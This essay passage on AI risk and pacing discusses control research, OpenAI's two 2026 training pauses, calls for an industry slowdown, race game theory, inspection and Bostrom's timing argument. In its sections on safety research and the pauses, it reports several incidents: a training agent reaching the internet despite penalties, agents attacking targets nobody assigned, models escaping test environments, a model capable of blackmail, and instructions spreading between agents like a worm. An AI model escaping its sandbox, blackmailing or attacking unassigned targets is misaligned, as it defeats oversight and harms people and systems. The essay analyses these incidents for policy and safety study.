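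Experts do expect the speed of AI progress to affect a more ordinary harm, cybercrime. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. American losses had already doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. People will be able to check this forecast within five years, but it concerns criminals who use AI, not systems that escape their owners' control.

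## What could change the order of arrival?

People can make HLMI less likely to arrive before the control methods by finishing the methods sooner or by building more capable AI more slowly. Companies tried both in 2026. They used AI for some of their safety work, and OpenAI twice paused training because its safeguards had fallen behind. But nobody has found a way to make all the leading developers slow down together, and President Trump has rejected the idea.

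### Research that helps control more than capability

Only the gap between the date HLMI arrives and the date control methods are ready matters, so in the earlier worked example, having control methods ready five years sooner would help as much as delaying HLMI by five years, and nobody would have to stop building it. Bostrom calls the general approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

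Choosing the right research is difficult because much safety work also makes AI more capable. A project that brings control forward by six months and HLMI forward by two narrows the gap between them by four months. If it brings both forward by six months, the gap stays the same. Training a model to follow instructions may do little to narrow the gap, since it also gives companies a better product to sell and more money for the next model. A test that detects hidden goals should do more, because developers can use it to decide when to stop, and it doesn't make the model more capable.

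Safety research can also lead developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish developers should be willing to accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, a developer might refuse to launch a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe but accept anything under 6%. If a technique halves the risk to 5%, the developer launches, and the world's risk rises from zero to 5%. This matters less when developers would launch anyway, because then the technique only lowers the risk. That is probably the more realistic case, since the leading companies kept releasing models throughout 2026.

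The best argument for doing the research now is that models are finally capable enough to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. As the head of Anthropic, Amodei has an interest in concluding that building these models was useful. But the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support him on this point, because researchers can only train a tendency to blackmail out of a model that is capable of blackmail.

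Some research would show whether control is achievable in time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) puts this question first in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers what the American government should do if it took over the development of AGI. Control is probably easier than people feared if remedies for faults such as deception keep working as models grow, and harder if the faults resist every remedy. The people running a project could use this evidence to recognise that control would not be ready in time, and stop before a catastrophe.

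### AI that does safety research

AI can bring forward the date when high-level machine intelligence can be controlled, but only if it does safety work well. In 2026 it did this work well mainly on tasks where success was easy to recognise, such as trying to break another system's defences.

OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks other models in simulations while they learn to defend themselves. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, GPT-Red helped show that a malicious instruction can spread from one AI agent to another, much like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations, so it learned about this danger before meeting it in real use. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's strongest models had found several kinds of weakness in the barriers around its training, and that the company had then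 resumed training with stronger defences.

Claude also improved Kutasov and colleagues' training method by rewriting the example answers, but people had designed that experiment and used a test score to check whether the rewriting helped.

AI does much worse when it has to decide what is worth investigating. The tests by METR and by Kapoor and colleagues showed that models still do poor research when they design it themselves. Not all of those tests were about safety research, but safety research needs the same kind of judgement. So AI can already do much of the searching for faults, but people still have to decide which faults would matter and whether a method that works today will work on the next model.

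AI systems may also become harder to monitor just as they become more useful. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). The agent that reached the internet in September 2026 illustrates the problem. According to 北京商报, it escaped even though OpenAI's training already penalised that kind of behaviour.

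Hastings-Woodhouse recommends deciding in advance how far to trust machine researchers. A board would set firm limits on what they may do on their own, and people would supervise them more closely as they sped up the work. The project would also prepare a list of safety questions for them, so that they did not spend all their time on capability. But supervision that grows with the speed of research uses up part of the time the machines save, and a company in a race will want to relax it.

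### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories saw a real risk that, once companies automate AI research, capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so people who only wanted the option of a slowdown could sign alongside people who wanted one. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, commented that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the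 government got involved.

Amodei went further in September, when he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

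1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, permanently, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

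Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Elon Musk called Amodei "right", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, but Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted it to stay ahead.

The American government chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as the companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary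 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The accord is close to Amodei's first step, but it has little to do with what the July signatories requested, since better audits do not let anyone control the speed of the whole industry. In October, OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon", and has also suggested that all developers pass shared safety checks before building more capable AI. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Five months after the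 July statement, the tools its signatories asked for were still mostly proposals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The pauses at OpenAI are the clearest recent examples of a leading company holding back capability because its safeguards were not ready.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that the Astra model might have critical hacking ability | An agent in training found a way onto the internet |
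| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| Outcome | Some training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold | OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one |

OpenAI announced the August pause after it had lasted two weeks. The company used smaller training runs to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards before attempting the largest run, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources to safety and began to rewrite its safety framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would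 affect later releases. Astra came out the following month.

In September, OpenAI had relied on a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the pause. The company has not ruled out further pauses.

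These two episodes show that a company can stop expensive work at short notice and say what would allow it to restart. But such short pauses do little to change the order of arrival. Together they lasted less than four weeks, whereas control was five years behind in the earlier worked example. Their main value was that OpenAI could repair particular safeguards before it trained anything stronger.

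Outsiders cannot easily check the reasons for a pause. 刘 reports that some commentators called the August pause marketing, or wondered whether companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. The marketing theory is less convincing because OpenAI had good reason not to delay its next model. Its investors were already disappointed that revenue had grown by only 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. But the same pressure would also give OpenAI a reason to want an excuse for a failed run.

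Anthropic also slowed some work. 北京商报 reported that, after models escaped from outside companies' test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze part of its training set-up and paused non-essential training.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets half. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole prize is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 25% if both do. The first developer to race adds most of the risk, because one uncontrolled system is enough to cause the catastrophe.

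The table gives each developer's average result. In the middle column, developers care only about the prize, so a catastrophe counts as zero. In the last column, they also care about the harm to themselves and everyone else, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 150.

| What they do | Developers who care only about the prize | Developers who also care about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 47.5 each | 40 each |
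| One races and the other goes slowly | Racer 64, slow developer 16 | Racer 34, slow developer −14 |
| Both race | 37.5 each | 0 each |

Developers who care only about the prize will race. If the other developer goes slowly, racing brings 64 instead of 47.5, and if the other developer races, it brings 37.5 instead of 16. Both therefore race and get 37.5, although each would have got 47.5 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slowly will not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does. Solving it takes a penalty for racing, such as a fine of more than 21.5.

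Developers who also care about the harm have a different problem. Each would rather go slowly if the other does (a payoff of 40 instead of 34) and race if the other races (0 instead of −14), since much of the danger is then there anyway. They need assurance that the other will slow down rather than punishment for racing. With these numbers, each will slow down if it is more than 70% sure that the other will. The July signatories described something similar when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

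Anthropic's promises changed in the direction one would expect from the table. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in November in a public statement calling the company unsafe (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web). Anthropic now recommends its strictest measures to the whole industry instead of promising to follow them alone. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is weaker than a commitment tied to a measured ability, because it depends on the company's own judgment. But Anthropic also slowed some of its training in the same year, so a company may still pause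 without a promise to do so.

Good intentions can make the race worse. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said publicly that the company believed it was the only responsible AI developer and was racing to get there first for that reason. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will see winning as a service to humanity.

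Amodei answers that a careful company can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When researchers choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The table suggests that, for developers who care only about the prize, going slowly against a racer is worthwhile only if caution attracts enough staff and customers to keep about 47% of the prize, instead of 20%. Good practices can spread this way if they require little sacrifice, but a long delay probably requires too much.

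### What an inspector would have to show

For a joint slowdown to hold, each side needs good evidence that the other is keeping to it. Inspectors would have to find out, at least, where the other side's advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them to train a model beyond the agreed limit, and how much AI research its agents are doing.

The last is the hardest. A large training run occupies many chips for months, but research agents can run on the same chips that answer customers' questions. A company could respect every limit on training while thousands of agents developed better methods to use once the limits ended. Counting chips would not reveal this, so inspectors would also need to see what the agents were doing.

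Amodei compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks, and thinks they are the key to verifying any promise about pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why this approach is promising but difficult. METR's staff learned a lot about the company's speed but did not verify how much computing power went to safety.

Rival governments are unlikely to give each other the kind of access an employee has. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a separate project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, including chips with built-in regulatory controls. The project would have to start well before anyone needed its results, because chips already in data centres lack such controls.

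Inspectors also have to be quick. If they had a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, they would have a 72% chance of finding it within a year, which might deter most cheats. But if three months of secret work were enough to gain a decisive lead, they would have only a 27% chance of finding it in time. Faster AI progress makes every agreement harder to enforce, since the same delay in detection gives a cheat a longer lead.

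An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown may be harder to agree on than limits on nuclear weapons were during the Cold War. Missile silos are visible from satellites, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Advanced AI still needs very large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, so training may be easier to monitor than the finished models.

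### The American and Chinese governments

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but, as far as their public statements show, not about how fast it is developed. After a state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

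A hotline could keep each government from suspecting the other of a deliberate attack if an escaped AI system attacked computers in both countries. Regular dialogue could also build some of the trust that inspections need. But neither the hotline nor the dialogue obliges either country to develop AI more slowly.

China has rejected the companies' calls to pace AI development. TechRadar reports that officials described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and "serve no one's interests".

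The objection has some basis in what Amodei wrote. He described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world and presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. To a Chinese official, this can look like a request to accept second place permanently. In the payoff table, China would be agreeing to go slowly for a payoff of 20 instead of 50.

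That is a good reason to distrust the terms, but the danger could still be real. An AI that escaped from an American company could harm China as well. A proposal that China could accept would probably have to say what China would get in return, such as access to chips, a share in setting the rules, or inspections of American companies as strict as those of Chinese ones. Each would be unpopular in Washington, where Trump sums up the competition as "whoever wins AI, wins".

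John Strand, the owner of a computer security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. He expects restrictions by single companies or countries to be very hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main developers negotiate together. He pointed out that the nuclear powers eventually discussed limits, once the consequences of their arms race had become serious enough.

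### What a delay would cost

A slowdown also delays whatever good the AI would have done. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares his expectation has to count the people who would die waiting for those cures, even if they think the delay is worthwhile.

Bostrom (2026) focuses on this drawback in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2014 he argued that control must come before superintelligence. He now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will eventually die without it. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people who already exist but not those of people who might be born later.

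In the simplest version of the calculation, people choose once whether to launch superintelligence. Suppose an average person has about 40 years left without it and would live for 1,400 years if it went well. Launching then gives more years of life on average as long as the risk of dying from it is no more than 97%.

Whether to launch now or later depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose launching now carried a 20% risk and research removed a fifth of the remaining risk every year. The first year of waiting would cut the risk by 4 percentage points, while waiting would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of people, the share who die each year. The benefit shrinks each year, and after eight years, with the risk down to about 3%, waiting longer would cause more deaths than it prevented. But if research removed only a fiftieth of the risk each year, the first year would cut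 it by 0.4 points, and it would be better to launch immediately. On this view, people who expect slow progress in safety research have less reason to delay.

Bostrom's fuller models account for safety progress, quality of life and people's preference for earlier benefits. In many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it into full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes after AGI is built because researchers learn most from a system that exists. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

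The weakest part of this plan is the assumption that a system is safe until it is released. At OpenAI, the serious incidents of July and September 2026 both involved models that the company had not released. A much more capable model could do damage during the months that Bostrom sets aside for making it safe.

The calculation also equates a 97% risk that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for 1,400 years of life for the rest, a trade most people would find monstrous. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes, as if a planner alone could decide on the operation. Counting future generations changes the answer too, since extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a ten-year delay would affect them very little. Bostrom limits his conclusions to the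 person-affecting view, so these objections count more against using the paper to set policy than against its arithmetic.

A delay can also hand the lead to someone less careful. This risk depends on how long the delay lasts and who is behind. A company six months ahead can pause for two weeks and keep most of its lead, but a year-long pause would leave the decisions to its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that democratic countries should stop autocracies from dominating the world with AI, but doubts that racing is a reliable way to do it. An uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, wherever it was built.

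Finally, whoever controls a slowdown gains power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company had to slow down equally, the one in front would stay there, with less risk of being overtaken.

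If a government took over the decision by running a single state project, it could pause without falling behind a domestic competitor. But the project's leaders would control the most powerful technology in the country, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the emergencies such a project should plan for. She recommends that Congress authorize a board of technical experts to block the training of new models, and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to call an emergency pause.

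The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the rules limit. If they limited only the release of new models, companies could keep using their strongest systems in private while everyone else waited. Limits on training would stop that advantage from growing but would also delay the cures.
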